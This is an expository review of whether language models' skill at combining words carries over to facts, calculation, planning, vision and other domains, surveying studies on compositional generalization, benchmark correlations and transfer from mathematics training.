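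### Early failures in newer models

Models have overcome several of the early failures. Millière and Buckner report that many transformers now reach good or perfect accuracy on tests such as SCAN and COGS, thanks to changes in design, extra training examples or meta-learning. Prompting has worked even on SCAN's longer commands. In 2022 Denny Zhou and colleagues at Google gave a version of GPT-3 a prompt with 14 examples that showed how to break a command into shorter ones and solve those in order. The model got at least 99% of the longer commands right, compared with about 16% when the examples only showed step-by-step reasoning. Part of this success came from the prompt, which supplied the method for breaking up commands, but the model had no special training for the task.

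Examples in the prompt seem to matter in general. *A Survey on Compositional Generalization in Applications* (2023) describes experiments by Qiu and colleagues on translating sentences into formal representations of their meaning. After further training on the task, larger models did no better on new combinations than smaller ones, and sometimes did worse. With examples in the prompt instead, larger models did better than smaller ones, but still not as well as smaller models that had been trained further.

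*The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* offers a possible reason. A network can learn a task by adjusting its weights (its internal numbers) during training, or by using examples in its prompt while the weights stay fixed. The study finds that a network learning from its prompt can combine new parts as people do, even where ordinary training fails. Large language models can do this too, although nobody trained them on episodes like Lake and Baroni's. This may be because ordinary text often introduces a new term and then uses it in new ways, so predicting the next word gives similar practice.

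SCAN and COGS have been public for years and may be in the training data of current models, so they can't establish how good those models are. The newest model in any of the studies above is o3-mini, from January 2025. It is therefore unknown whether the best models of late 2026 still overlook a missing verb or misjudge sentences that are only partly acceptable.

Lake and Baroni's game with coloured circles would make a better test. Its words have no meaning until the prompt supplies one, so a tester can invent a new language for every trial, and people can play it under the same conditions. A tester could also measure productivity by making the instructions longer or more deeply nested without changing the vocabulary. Lake and Baroni's own network lacked this part of the skill on SCAN and COGS.

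## Does skill at combining words carry over to facts, calculation, planning and vision?

A language model that perfectly played Lake and Baroni's game with invented words would show that it can combine new words by rule. It might still fail to link two facts it knows, carry a digit in a long sum, or tell a picture of a mug on a book from one of a book on a mug. There are serious arguments for and against expecting the skill to carry over, and they imply different results when researchers train a model in one domain and test it in another.

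### The single-operation argument

The case for expecting the skill to carry over goes roughly like this:

1. New sentences, long sums, plans and visual scenes all consist of known parts in definite roles.
2. One operation puts parts into roles, and it works the same way whatever the parts are.
3. Training on language builds or improves that operation.
4. So a system that learns to combine words can also combine facts, numbers, actions and objects, once it knows them.

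The language-of-thought hypothesis, which Jerry Fodor developed in the 1970s, supports the second premise. It holds that people think in an inner system of symbols with its own grammar, distinct from English or any other spoken language. In a 2022 review, the philosophers Jake Quilty-Dunn, Nicolas Porot and Eric Mandelbaum argued that experiments on vision, infants and animals all show signs of such a system. One feature of such a system is that a role stays the same whoever fills it, so "the one who bites" can be a dog or a man.

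If infants and animals have this operation, people don't get it from language, which weakens the third premise for humans. The premise is more plausible for a language model, because its weights start out random and it has to learn any such operation in training, which is mostly on text.

Researchers have also found mechanisms inside language models that seem to work the same way whatever the content. In 2022 Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic described induction heads, a type of attention head, which is a component that carries information from one place in a text to another. If a text contains A followed by B, and A appears again, an induction head makes B more likely to come next, even when A and B are random tokens. A year later, Jiahai Feng and Jacob Steinhardt found that when a text says where several people live, models attach matching internal marks to each person and that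 person's country. When they swapped the marks, the model assigned the countries to the wrong people.

Such mechanisms could in principle work on digits or building blocks as well as on people and countries. But the items in all these experiments were tokens in a prompt, so the experiments don't show that the mechanisms also work on facts stored in a network's weights or on details of an image.

### The separate-abilities argument

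The opposing case comes from Mahowald, Blank and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociating Language and Thought in Large Language Models*. They distinguish formal linguistic competence, which is knowing the rules and patterns of a language, from functional linguistic competence, which is using the language in the world. Functional competence also requires reasoning, knowledge, keeping track of a situation and understanding other people. Combining the meanings of words belongs to formal competence on their account. Applied to models, their argument runs as follows:

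1. The brain areas that process language, including the combination of word meanings, don't do arithmetic or logic.
2. So language and thought are separate abilities, and a person can have one without the other.
3. Next-word prediction trains the first ability directly, and the second only in so far as predicting text requires it.
4. So a model's skill with words predicts little about how well it thinks.

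The evidence for the first premise is strong. Brain scans show that the language areas respond reliably when people read or hear sentences, but not when they do sums, reason logically or work out what a computer program does. Logic and mathematics engage a different network, even when the problem is stated in words. People with global aphasia have lost nearly all their language, usually through a stroke, yet some can still play chess, do arithmetic and reason about cause and effect. Conversely, people with semantic dementia can go on speaking while they lose knowledge such as the colour of a pumpkin.

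Models' abilities looked similarly uneven when the argument appeared. On BLiMP, a benchmark of grammatical minimal pairs, a model trained on about as much language as a child hears scored 86%, against 89% for people. The contrast was even clearer on China's college entrance examination. *Brain in a Vat* (Ma, Zhang and Zhu, 2023) reproduces GPT-4's results, which were 93% in English, against a human average of 69%, and 16% on mathematics questions without answer options, against a human average of 73%.

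The best models of late 2026 no longer have that profile, since GPT-6 Astra solves nearly all of FrontierMath's hardest problems. This doesn't refute the argument, because Mahowald and colleagues said that functional competence often needs specialised training beyond next-word prediction, and GPT-6 Astra had a good deal of that training.

One better objection to using the evidence from the brain is that it shows which areas an adult uses for a task, whereas transfer is about how a skill is learned. A child might need language to learn exact numbers and later do sums without it. Mahowald and colleagues themselves mention that children with late access to language are late to reason about other people, and that knowing number words predicts whether someone can represent exact numbers. An adult who loses language after a stroke has already had these benefits.

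Two brain areas could each contain the same machinery for combining parts, so separate locations don't prove that the operations differ. But practice with one copy wouldn't necessarily improve the other, so a common operation of this kind wouldn't be enough to predict transfer.

A language model is also organised differently from a brain, with a single network that learns from stories, code and algebra at once. Mahowald and colleagues accept that differently built systems can behave alike, and that a model trained only on language could acquire much of functional competence. They present the idea that models need separate mechanisms as speculation. Their warning against inferring one ability from the other without a test is still sensible.

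### Linking two facts

Facts are a good place to start, because a model can store thousands of them as ordinary sentences. In 2022 Ofir Press and colleagues measured how often models fail to combine two facts they know. A model may know where a singer was born and that country's calling code, and still give the wrong answer when someone asks for the calling code of the singer's birthplace. They defined the compositionality gap as

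$$\text{gap} = P(\text{combined question wrong} \mid \text{both parts right}).$$

For GPT-3 the gap was about 40%, and it didn't shrink in larger versions. The larger versions recalled more facts, but they were no better at combining the ones they recalled.

Outsiders cannot check which facts appeared together in a commercial model's training text. Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, avoided this problem by inventing 100,000 people, each with one friend, one enemy and attributes such as a birthday, university and employer. They trained small GPT-2 models from scratch on biographies of all these people. For some of the people, the training text also contained combined facts, such as the birthday of a person's friend. They then trained the models to answer questions about three quarters of that group and tested them on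 the remaining quarter.

The models' accuracy on single questions such as "When was Thierry born?" reached 97% or more. The table shows how they did on questions that combine two or three facts.

| Combined facts in the training text | Two facts, people with combined facts | Three facts, same people | Two facts, all other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friend left unnamed, in sentences | 54% | 1% | 1% |
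| Friend named, in sentences | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Best mixture of formats | 76% | 1% | 1% |

No format helped with people whose facts had never appeared together. A model with a general operation for linking facts should have succeeded with at least some of these people. Practice at combining two facts also didn't help with combining three, even for the same people.

Much of the 76% may be recall. If the training text already gives the birthday of Zinedine's friend without naming the friend, a model can learn that date as another fact about Zinedine. This would explain why sentences that did name the friend did not help on their own, and why the models could not combine three facts. Karmim and colleagues likewise conclude that the models had learned associations about particular people rather than a reusable way of combining facts.

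These models are tiny by current standards, and they had to answer without writing out any steps. The failure also concerns facts stored in the weights, whereas Karmim and colleagues cite earlier work in which models could combine facts when both were in the prompt, where copying mechanisms such as induction heads can access them. A large model's training text may also cover most well-known people in many combinations, which could make up for the missing operation.

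### Calculation and planning

In calculation, the usual difficulty is the number of steps. In 2023 Nouha Dziri and colleagues tested models on multiplication, logic puzzles and an optimisation problem. GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly only 59% of the time. After they trained GPT-3 on a very large number of multiplications, it was almost perfect on problems of the sizes it had seen but failed on larger ones. They concluded that the models were matching pieces of calculations from training instead of applying the method, and that small errors accumulated over the steps.

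In *Scaling Reasoning Hop Exposes Weaknesses*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) looked at where such errors occur. They gave four small open models seven tasks from calculation, symbol manipulation and coding, all with written steps. They could make each task longer without changing the method.

Accuracy fell as the tasks grew longer, and one or two kinds of error accounted for most of the fall. In a task with 50 actions by named people, 78.6% of the errors made by Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B came from recalling the wrong name, even though the model had the right method.

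Li and colleagues traced such errors to attention heads that strengthened a wrong continuation while the network also carried the right one. Switching off a single head often restored the correct answer. When they knew exactly where the errors occurred, switching off heads raised Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy over the seven tasks from 41.7% to 61.3%. An automatic version that predicted where to intervene gained 6.8 points. Some of the same heads contributed to errors in several tasks, which is modest evidence that different domains share machinery, though shared machinery can spread weaknesses as well as skills.

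The best test of whether content matters in planning is an old one from Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University. The group asked models to plan how to rearrange stacks of blocks, then gave them the same problems with the names of the actions replaced by unrelated words. In 2024 Llama 3.1 405B solved 62.6% of the ordinary problems, and no model without reasoning training solved even 5% of the renamed ones. OpenAI's o1-preview solved 97.8% of the ordinary problems and 52.8% of the renamed ones. A model whose planning didn't depend on content would have scored about the same on both. But the renamed problems are also harder to read, because familiar words such as "attack" no longer have their usual meanings, and people might find them harder too.

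In *Compositional Self-Improvement*, Shin, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model can teach itself to solve larger problems by combining its answers to smaller ones. In one task, finding a route through a grid, a small network first learned to cross a single room. The researchers then joined rooms with corridors, linked the network's own routes through the separate rooms, and trained it on the combined routes, adding one room per round until there were 13.

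A network that started with 99.4% accuracy on single rooms ended with an average of 80.9% on grids of 2 to 13 rooms, while one that started with 79.9% reached only 19.4%. Networks trained on their own direct answers to the larger grids improved little or not at all. So a network can learn longer routes from shorter ones if it is very reliable on the short ones and someone else specifies how to divide the problem.

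Two of the other tasks show that what a network learns in this way can vary a lot. For the addition task, Shin and colleagues built long sums from short blocks and discarded every case in which a digit had to carry from one block to the next. The network still learned to solve sums with such carries. In the other task, a network had to find the longest run of a repeated symbol in a string. Its accuracy fell to nearly zero when a run crossed the join between two strings and was three symbols longer than any run in either part. The two networks had the same size and similar training. However, carries still occurred inside the blocks, so the addition network only had to apply them in a new position, while the other network had never had a correct example of such a long run.

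A more realistic task gave a result similar to the one about invented people. Shin and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-2B on 119 individual text-processing commands, then on sequences of commands. On new sequences of two to six commands, it was right 88% of the time if all the commands had also appeared in training sequences, 73% if one had not, and 46% if none had. Practising commands in combination helped again, but this model could also combine many commands it had only practised alone.

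### Composed scenes

Understanding a scene requires combining its parts when the objects alone don't determine what it shows. Winoground, a 2022 benchmark by Tristan Thrush and colleagues, pairs two images with two captions that use the same words in a different order, such as "some plants surrounding a lightbulb" and "a lightbulb surrounding some plants". People matched captions to images easily, while no model did much better than chance. Later researchers found that some items were also difficult because they required unusual background knowledge or involved details that were hard to see.

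In a cleaner experiment, Declan Campbell and colleagues asked models such as GPT-4o in 2024 to find an object among others. The models did well when the object had a colour of its own. When it shared its colour with some objects and its shape with others, so that only the combination identified it, they got worse as the number of objects grew. People make similar mistakes when they see a picture only for an instant. Language models of that period could bind items in text, such as which person lived in which country, but they still mixed up the features of objects in a picture.

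These models are all old. Much newer ones correctly answer most of the elementary visual questions in Humanity's First Exam, though vision still accounts for most of the errors on that test. Those errors could come from encoding the image poorly or from failing to combine what the encoding contains.

### Comparing domains and changing the training

None of the results so far show how training on language affects another domain. A closer test is to give a model tasks from two domains that require the same kind of combination. Xu, Shi and Liang (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Have Compositional Ability?*, did this with open models from Meta and Mistral. The prompt gave separate examples of two simple rules, such as writing a word in capitals if it has an asterisk and swapping two words in brackets. The model then had to apply both rules to one input. In a control, the examples already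 showed both rules together.

| Rules | Each rule alone | Both rules | Both, after combined examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals for a word, add one to a number | 99%, 100% | 97% | 100% |
| Capitals, then swap two words | 100%, 100% | 37% | 100% |
| Capitals for the sum of two written-out numbers | 99%, 99% | 44% | 100% |
| Remainder after division, and a sum plus one | 43%, 90% | 1% | 12% |

These are the results for Llama 2 70B. If it had applied the two rules independently, it would have got nearly everything right in the second row and about 39% ($0.43\times0.90$) in the last. It did far worse in both. Its score in the last row was still low even after it was given combined examples, so the arithmetic was also a problem there.

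Xu and colleagues also built linguistic tasks from COGS and a related dataset, in which the models had to turn sentences into formulas while making two grammatical changes at once. The models did fairly well, and larger ones did better. The researchers concluded that models combine linguistic tasks better than logical ones, perhaps because natural language resembles their training text.

This comparison has two flaws. First, Xu and colleagues required an exact match on the logical tasks but counted the share of words that needed correction on the linguistic ones, so an answer with one wrong word in ten would be wrong by the first measure and 90% right by the second. Second, the linguistic tasks made their two changes in different parts of the sentence, as in the table's first row, where the model did almost perfectly on a task with a number in it. Most of the logical tasks applied one rule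 to the result of the other. The evidence therefore supports a difference between rules that apply side by side and rules that apply in sequence better than one between language and logic. The experiment also compares two domains in finished models and doesn't test transfer.

In 2024 Jackson Petty, Sjoerd van Steenkiste and Tal Linzen tested transfer by training models from scratch on different mixtures of computer code and ordinary text. In one series the total amount of data stayed the same, so more code meant less text. In another they added code to a fixed amount of text. More code improved results on arithmetic and on tasks like COGS, where the output is a formula, but it tended to worsen results on tasks that depend on English grammar or knowledge of the world.

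Practice with code helped most where the answer looked somewhat like code, but if composition were a single skill, it should have helped with all new combinations. Someone who believes in a single skill could reply that code also taught the models a format, and that the loss in grammar came from having less text. The second series weakens that reply, because the amount of text didn't fall. Either way, the training was on code and the tests were partly on language, so the experiment gives little evidence about transfer out of language.

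The same holds for recent work that begins training with data containing no words. In *Procedural Pretraining*, Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained networks first on balanced brackets, sorted lists and other data generated by simple rules, and then on English, code or mathematics. Although the first stage made up as little as 0.1% to 0.3% of the data, the networks learned faster in the second. They needed only 55% of the usual English text, 67% of the code or 86% of the mathematics to predict equally well.

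The benefit depended on the structure of the data. When Jiang and colleagues shuffled the symbols, it disappeared in the simple tasks they used as a check. This is good evidence that networks can reuse something abstract across domains, but the networks didn't learn one general skill. Training on brackets raised accuracy at finding an item in a long list from 10% to 98%, while training on the patterns of a cellular automaton (a row of cells that changes by a fixed rule) was better preparation for a form of addition. Transferring the whole network could also do harm. After training on copying sequences, networks that kept only their attention layers scored 80 percentage points higher at finding items than those that kept everything.

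Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026), in *Logic Before Language*, used formal proofs for the first stage of training. They wrote 247 logical rules, generated proofs from them, and trained a network to supply the next step. They then kept the inner layers but discarded everything tied to the symbols, so the network could not carry over anything about particular words. Finally, they trained it on about 100 billion tokens of English.

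| First stage | Average over 17 language tasks | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Logical proofs | 87.4% | 11.07 |
| Bracket languages | 80.3% | 11.07 |
| None | 77.3% | 11.18 |
| Sorting and similar tasks | 76.8% | 11.09 |

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts new text. By this measure, the first two networks predict English equally well, yet their scores differ by 7.1 points on the tasks, which include reading comprehension and combinations of simple operations. Grammar scores on BLiMP levelled off at around 80% for all four networks within the first quarter of training, while the other skills kept improving. Both results fit the claim that fluency predicts little about a model's other skills, although the BLiMP scores may also have levelled off because the networks were small.

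The averages somewhat overstate the benefit of the first stage, because Cheng and colleagues kept a task only if at least one network with a first stage reached 80% on it. They would have dropped a task at which only the ordinary network succeeded. This selection can't easily explain the 7.1-point difference between two networks that both had a first stage, unless only the logic network reached 80% on most of the tasks.

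Two other studies further trained models that already knew language. In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026), models were trained to build data structures from numbers, then tested on the same problem recast as patients phoning a clinic to book appointments. The gains were modest. They were also small on a related structure that required one new operation, and training directly on that structure helped much more. *SkillComposer* (2026) describes a small model that learned to assemble written procedures for a larger one to carry out. After training only on tasks for AI agents, the small model raised the larger one's score on a coding benchmark from 81.4% to 82.9%, which the paper presents as confirmation of a general-purpose ability. A gain of 1.5 points is weak evidence for that, especially as coding and agent tasks have much in common.

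### Starting from language

Lu's experiment is the one that tests transfer in the direction the single-operation argument needs, from language to other domains. In 2021 Kevin Lu and colleagues took GPT-2, which had learned only from text, and froze nearly all of its weights. They trained only the input and output layers and a few small parts in between, about 0.1% of the network. They then tested it on strings of bits, small photographs and protein sequences. It did about as well as networks of the same design that had been fully trained on each task. On one set of photographs it classified about 72% correctly, compared with 62% for a frozen network with random weights. Lu and colleagues suggested that language training had produced something like a universal engine for computation.

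Danielle Rothermel and colleagues soon showed that this claim was too strong. Lu's group had used a single learning rate, the setting that determines how far each training step changes the weights. When Rothermel's group chose a suitable rate for each case, the frozen network lost its advantage over networks trained from scratch. But when they let all of GPT-2's pretrained weights change, it matched or beat networks trained from scratch on every task.

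So training on language can help a network with quite different data, but only as a starting point that further training has to adapt. This supports a weak form of the argument's third premise. It provides little evidence about composition, since classifying a photograph mostly requires recognising what is in it. The benefit could also come from something simpler than a reusable operation, such as weights of a convenient size. Jiang and colleagues shuffled the weights within each layer, which destroyed the benefit in their simple tasks and ruled out that explanation for their bracket and sorting data. However, their networks hadn't started from language.

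Neither group varied how much practice the network had in combining words. Few experiments start with language and then measure composition in a second domain. Most either start with code or formal symbols, or measure something other than composition.

### Written steps and software that does the combining

Models may not need to combine everything inside the network. Press and colleagues found that their gap narrowed a great deal when the model first wrote out and answered the smaller questions. Once it has written down the singer's birthplace, it needs to recall only one fact about a country, rather than combine two stored facts.

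Writing out steps replaces the problem of combining information with the problem of keeping track of it, which models can also fail at. The models in Li's long tasks wrote out their steps and still recalled the wrong names. Written steps also don't help a model that divides the problem wrongly.

Software around the model, called a harness, can take over some of the tracking. Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026) studied a harness called the Recursive Language Model, which keeps a long document outside the model's prompt, in *Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*. The model writes a short program that splits the document, sends each piece to a fresh copy of the model, and combines the answers. Each copy receives only a short, familiar kind of question, even if the whole task is new.

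The researchers trained Qwen3-30B on short tasks, with and without the harness, and tested it on versions 2 to 64 times as long. Its results on the long tasks closely followed its training results when it used the harness, but improved much less when it didn't. The harness also helped skills carry over between subjects. A model that had learned to find texts in a similar writing style did better at finding similar mathematics problems, and one that had learned to sort questions by type did better at spotting spam. Nearly the same program can solve both tasks in each pair, although their content differs.

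Zhang and colleagues found that training carried over weakly to eight harder benchmarks, where the work is divided differently than in the training tasks.

| | Qwen3-30B | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|
| No harness | 22.6 | 30.5 |
| Harness, no extra training | 15.3 | 46.1 |
| Harness, trained on short tasks | 22.3 | 48.5 |
| Harness, trained on tasks made to fit the benchmarks | 25.0 | 52.9 |

The harness made the stronger model much better immediately, but it made the weaker model worse until that model had special training. The harness therefore doesn't provide composition by itself, since a model must already be able to work out how to divide a problem before software can help it carry out the division. In the last row, some of that ability also came from another model, Claude Opus 5.5, which had designed the practice tasks around suitable ways to divide each benchmark.

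Zhang and colleagues also chained tasks together. They trained another version of Qwen3.8-27B on worked examples and picked 87 tasks, of which it solved 97.5% when given them one at a time. If success on each task were independent, it would have completed about $0.975^4$, or 90%, of chains of four, but it completed 55.2%. When they told it to hand the remaining tasks to a fresh copy of itself after each one, the figure dropped to 47.2%. After they trained it on examples of these handoffs, the figure rose to 77.5%.

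The network and the harness each do part of the combining. The network determines what the pieces are, and the program joins them exactly and keeps track of every name. Mahowald and colleagues expected progress from this sort of division, with a language model linked to other parts that handle structured operations. But a supporter of the single operation can point out that the same program worked for writing styles and for mathematics problems. The program does not depend on the content, much as the argument's second premise requires, although the model needed training and a suitable harness to write it.

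## When training in one domain improves another

Some models that learned one kind of task with a software harness also improved at another kind that nearly the same program could solve. Researchers have looked for such gains across many more domains, either by comparing finished models' scores on many benchmarks or by training a model in one domain and testing it in others. Comparing scores requires far fewer resources, but only the training experiments can show what caused a gain.

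### Scores that rise together

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists study this pattern with factor analysis, which looks for a few hidden quantities that could account for the correlations among many scores. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell et al., 2023) applied factor analysis to language models and found three factors, which seemed to correspond to comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting text). Models with extra training to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning but worse at language modelling.

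*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) adds that Burnell's sample had only 29 models, and that comprehension correlated 0.51 with reasoning and 0.70 with the logarithm of model size. It also describes a later analysis that found one factor that mattered for every benchmark and a narrower one for knowledge, reading and writing. This appears to be the 2024 study of 591 models by David Ilić and Gilles Gignac. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), Ruan and colleagues summarised the scores of models trained only to predict the next word using a general component and two smaller ones, for reasoning and programming.

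The pattern has persisted in newer models. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) finds that a single factor accounts for 75% of the variation in 156 models' scores on ten widely used benchmarks. Epoch AI's *benchmark correlations* compares how 17 benchmarks rank the same models. The median correlation was 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. A model's rank on one benchmark therefore predicts its rank on a benchmark from another category almost as well as on one from the same category.

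Epoch AI's index of many benchmarks relies on this agreement. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) explains the method, which places every model's capability and every benchmark's difficulty on one scale. Much of the variation that the scale leaves out is also systematic. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes a second dimension, named after Anthropic's Claude models. Two models with the same overall score can therefore have different strengths, much as GPT-6 Astra leads on mathematics while Claude Fable 5.1 leads on software engineering.

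An individual model's scores look much less like the product of a single ability. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) follows a standard theory of intelligence in dividing human cognition into ten broad abilities, each worth up to 10 points. GPT-4 scored 27 out of 100 and GPT-5 scored 57. GPT-5 earned full marks for mathematics, but both models scored zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning new information.

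Whether such a gap should lower the total is a matter of definition. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) argues that it should, because a severe weakness in one ability usually impairs a person as a whole. The paper calculates the total under different assumptions about how far strong abilities can make up for weak ones. If they can compensate fully, GPT-5's total stays at 57, but if the total is a product of the ten scores, the single zero makes it zero. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes reporting a profile of ten faculties, with performance on each compared with that of a sample of people.

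Models can show a strong general factor and still have uneven abilities, because factor analysis is based on differences between models. If every model scores zero for memory storage, that ability adds nothing to the differences, and one factor could explain all of them even though every model has the same severe weakness.

### Why correlation does not show transfer

Suppose four developers each build a chatbot from two separate networks, one for sentences and one for arithmetic. The networks share no weights or training data. Each developer splits its budget equally between the two networks, and every doubling of the budget adds 10 points to the sentence score and 15 to the arithmetic score.

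| Budget | Sentences | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 30 |
| 2 | 50 | 45 |
| 4 | 60 | 60 |
| 8 | 70 | 75 |

The two scores correlate perfectly, and a factor analysis would find a single factor behind both. But if the first developer doubles its spending on sentences alone, its sentence score rises to 50 and its arithmetic score stays at 30. Nothing transfers between the two skills, because only the size of the budget connects them.

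Real scores are noisier, but the argument still holds. Suppose the budget accounts for 73% of the variation between models in each skill and the rest is independent. The correlation between the skills is then $\sqrt{0.73}\times\sqrt{0.73}=0.73$, which happens to equal the median correlation across all 17 of Epoch AI's benchmarks. Epoch AI's *benchmark scores are well correlated* points out that differences in release date also raise the correlations between benchmarks that cover long periods, because models released years apart differ on almost any task.

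The correlations are still useful for prediction, whatever their cause. If developers keep improving many skills together, a new model's mathematics score is a reasonable guide to its science score. It is least reliable for models given a great deal of extra training in one domain, where the prediction depends on whether gains transfer to the other.

### Training on mathematics alone

Most experiments on transfer train models on mathematics, because a program can check the answers. They provide little direct evidence about practice in combining words, but they show how far gains from training can extend beyond the trained domain. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 20 open models with extra training in reasoning. It used four mathematics benchmarks, four of "other reasoning" (science, code, planning and medicine) and four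 of "non-reasoning", which included following instructions and answering questions about a passage.

To compare gains, they defined a Transferability Index. If a model scores $R_b^{\text{before}}$ on benchmark $b$ before the extra training and $R_b^{\text{after}}$ afterwards, its average relative gain on a group $g$ of benchmarks is

$$\Delta_g=\frac{1}{|g|}\sum_{b\in g}\frac{R_b^{\text{after}}-R_b^{\text{before}}}{R_b^{\text{before}}},$$

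and the index for that group is

$$\text{TI}_g = 100\times\frac{\Delta_g}{\Delta_{\text{math}}} .$$

An index of 50 means that the other group's average relative gain was half that in mathematics. If mathematics improved, a negative index means that the other group got worse.

Huan and colleagues list the index for 15 models. On non-reasoning tasks, it was negative for all nine models trained by SFT, which trains a model to imitate example answers, and positive for five of the six trained by RL, which rewards a model for correct answers it generates itself. On other reasoning tasks, it was positive for all but one model. They conclude that the training method predicts transfer better than a model's size or family.

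However, the two groups also had different starting points. All six RL models began as base models, which have been trained only to predict the next word. Seven of the nine SFT models began as models that already followed instructions, so their scores on a test of following instructions had further to fall. This difference can't be the whole explanation, since the two SFT models that began as base models also had a negative index, but it makes the comparison less clear.

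For a fairer comparison, the researchers used either RL or SFT to train the same base model, Alibaba's Qwen3-14B-Base, on the same 47,000 mathematics problems. RL rewarded only correct final answers. SFT used correct solutions from the larger Qwen3-32B, with long written reasoning in one version and without it in another.

RL raised the average mathematics score from 27.7% to 53.8%, and SFT with long reasoning raised it to 49.8%. On non-reasoning tasks, the average rose from 45.7% to 53.2% after RL but fell to 21.1% after SFT.

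SFT also changed the model's writing much more than RL did. When asked for a resignation email, the RL model chose 14 tokens that the base model would have ranked differently. The SFT model chose 158 such tokens, including many words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively" that belong in a solution to a hard problem. Huan and colleagues suggest that RL mostly strengthens what a model can already do, while SFT moves it towards another model's habits.

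Part of this difference could come from the learning rate, which controls the size of each training step and was 50 times as high for SFT as for RL. These values are common for each method, so the experiment reasonably compares SFT and RL as developers use them. But it doesn't show that imitation itself causes the damage, because SFT with a lower learning rate might have changed the model less.

### One benchmark behind most of the gain

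Huan and colleagues report an index of 79.6 for the RL model on other reasoning tasks. The scores behind this index are very uneven, so it would be misleading to say that four fifths of the improvement in mathematics carried over.

| Benchmark | Before | After RL | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 42.6 | 57.7 | 35% |
| LiveCodeBench (code) | 29.7 | 40.6 | 37% |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 65.4 | 511% |
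| HeadQA (medicine) | 37.6 | 40.2 | 7% |

The planning benchmark accounts for about 87% of the summed relative gain because the base model scored only 10.7% on it, and dividing by a small starting score makes a relative gain very large. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, a 2026 forum post, objects to such comparisons more generally, arguing that equal steps in a benchmark score need not be equal steps in ability.

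Some of the paper's printed figures are also wrong. The four scores after RL average 51.0%, not 60.0%. The paper's formula gives an index of 83.9 for the RL model, not 79.6, and 85.7 for SFT with long reasoning, not 68.6. With these corrections, the SFT model has the higher index, which reverses the printed order. Removing the planning benchmark also changes the index a lot.

| Training | Index, all four benchmarks | Index without planning |
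|---|---|---|
| RL | 83.9 | 15.0 |
| SFT with long reasoning | 85.7 | −0.5 |
| SFT without long reasoning | 741.5 | −24.9 |

The last row shows another weakness of the index. This model improved little in mathematics, so the index divides its large gain in planning by a very small number. The resulting score of 741.5 makes the model look like the best example of transfer from mathematics, even though it improved the least in mathematics.

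Huan's main conclusion about RL and SFT holds without the planning benchmark, since RL still has a positive index and SFT doesn't. But the transfer is much smaller, with an index of 15 instead of 84. The result on non-reasoning tasks also depends heavily on one benchmark. The RL model's index there is 29.3, but about 88% of the summed gain comes from CoQA, a reading comprehension test on which the base model scored 10.0%. Without CoQA, the index is 4.6.

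### Better skill or better-formatted answers?

A score of 10.7% on ACPBench is also suspicious because random guessing on a multiple-choice test with four options per question would score about 25%. The base model may have answered many questions correctly, but in a form that the scoring program could not read. Training on any subject with automatically checked answers could fix this, because a model gets no reward unless the checking program can find its answer.

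A second measurement supports this explanation. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested the same base model on ACPBench and got 54.3%. After RL on mathematics, their model scored 66.1%, close to the 65.4% in Huan's experiment. But the two groups' scores for the untrained model differ by more than 40 points. If Huan's baseline were 54.3%, the gain in planning would be 20% instead of 511%, and the index for other reasoning tasks would fall from 83.9 to about 14. This is only a rough check because it mixes two test procedures.

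Format may explain some of the losses as well. HaluEval asks for a yes or no on whether an answer contains false information, so guessing should score about 50%. In Huan's experiment, the model scored 2.3% after SFT with long reasoning, and in the later experiment two different models scored 0.0% after SFT. A model that had forgotten the task could still guess, so a score of zero makes more sense if the models no longer gave a plain yes or no.

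Changes in format can't easily explain every gain. The base model already scored well above chance on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult four-option science questions, and still gained 15 points. On LiveCodeBench, programs have to pass tests, so better formatting helps only if the code is correct. To separate skill from format, researchers could first train the base model on very easy questions until it answered in the right format, then measure how much it gained from training on mathematics.

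### Transfer between six domains

*Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (Cheng, Hao and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest test of which domains help which others. The test uses GURU, a collection of 92,000 problems built for RL, with checkable answers in mathematics, code, science, logic, tables and simulation (predicting what a short program does without running it). The researchers trained Qwen2.5 base models of two sizes on 3,000 problems from one domain at a time and tested each model on all six domains.

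To guard against a format effect, they also continued each run until scores stopped rising, so that the model had time to learn how to answer, and included a larger base model that was better at following instructions from the start. Both sizes gave similar results.

Models improved at mathematics, code and science after training in other domains, but they improved little at logic, simulation and tables unless the training included problems from the same domain. The researchers think this is because next-word training includes a lot of mathematics, code and science, so RL on almost anything can bring out what the model has already learned. In the less familiar domains, the model has to learn something new during RL.

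This is plausible, but the experiment didn't vary how much of each domain the models had read. Task difficulty is a competing explanation. Even within mathematics and code, easier benchmarks gained more from training in other domains than harder ones did, and the tasks with the lowest starting scores gained almost nothing. Logic and simulation include some of these very hard tasks.

Results on zebra puzzles suggest that format matters too. In these logic puzzles, the solver uses clues to work out facts such as who lives in which house. After training on all of GURU, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 39.4%, while three models of the same size trained mainly on mathematics or science scored 1% or less. The scoring gives partial credit, so a randomly filled grid should usually get some. Scores so close to zero may mean that the three models didn't produce a usable grid.

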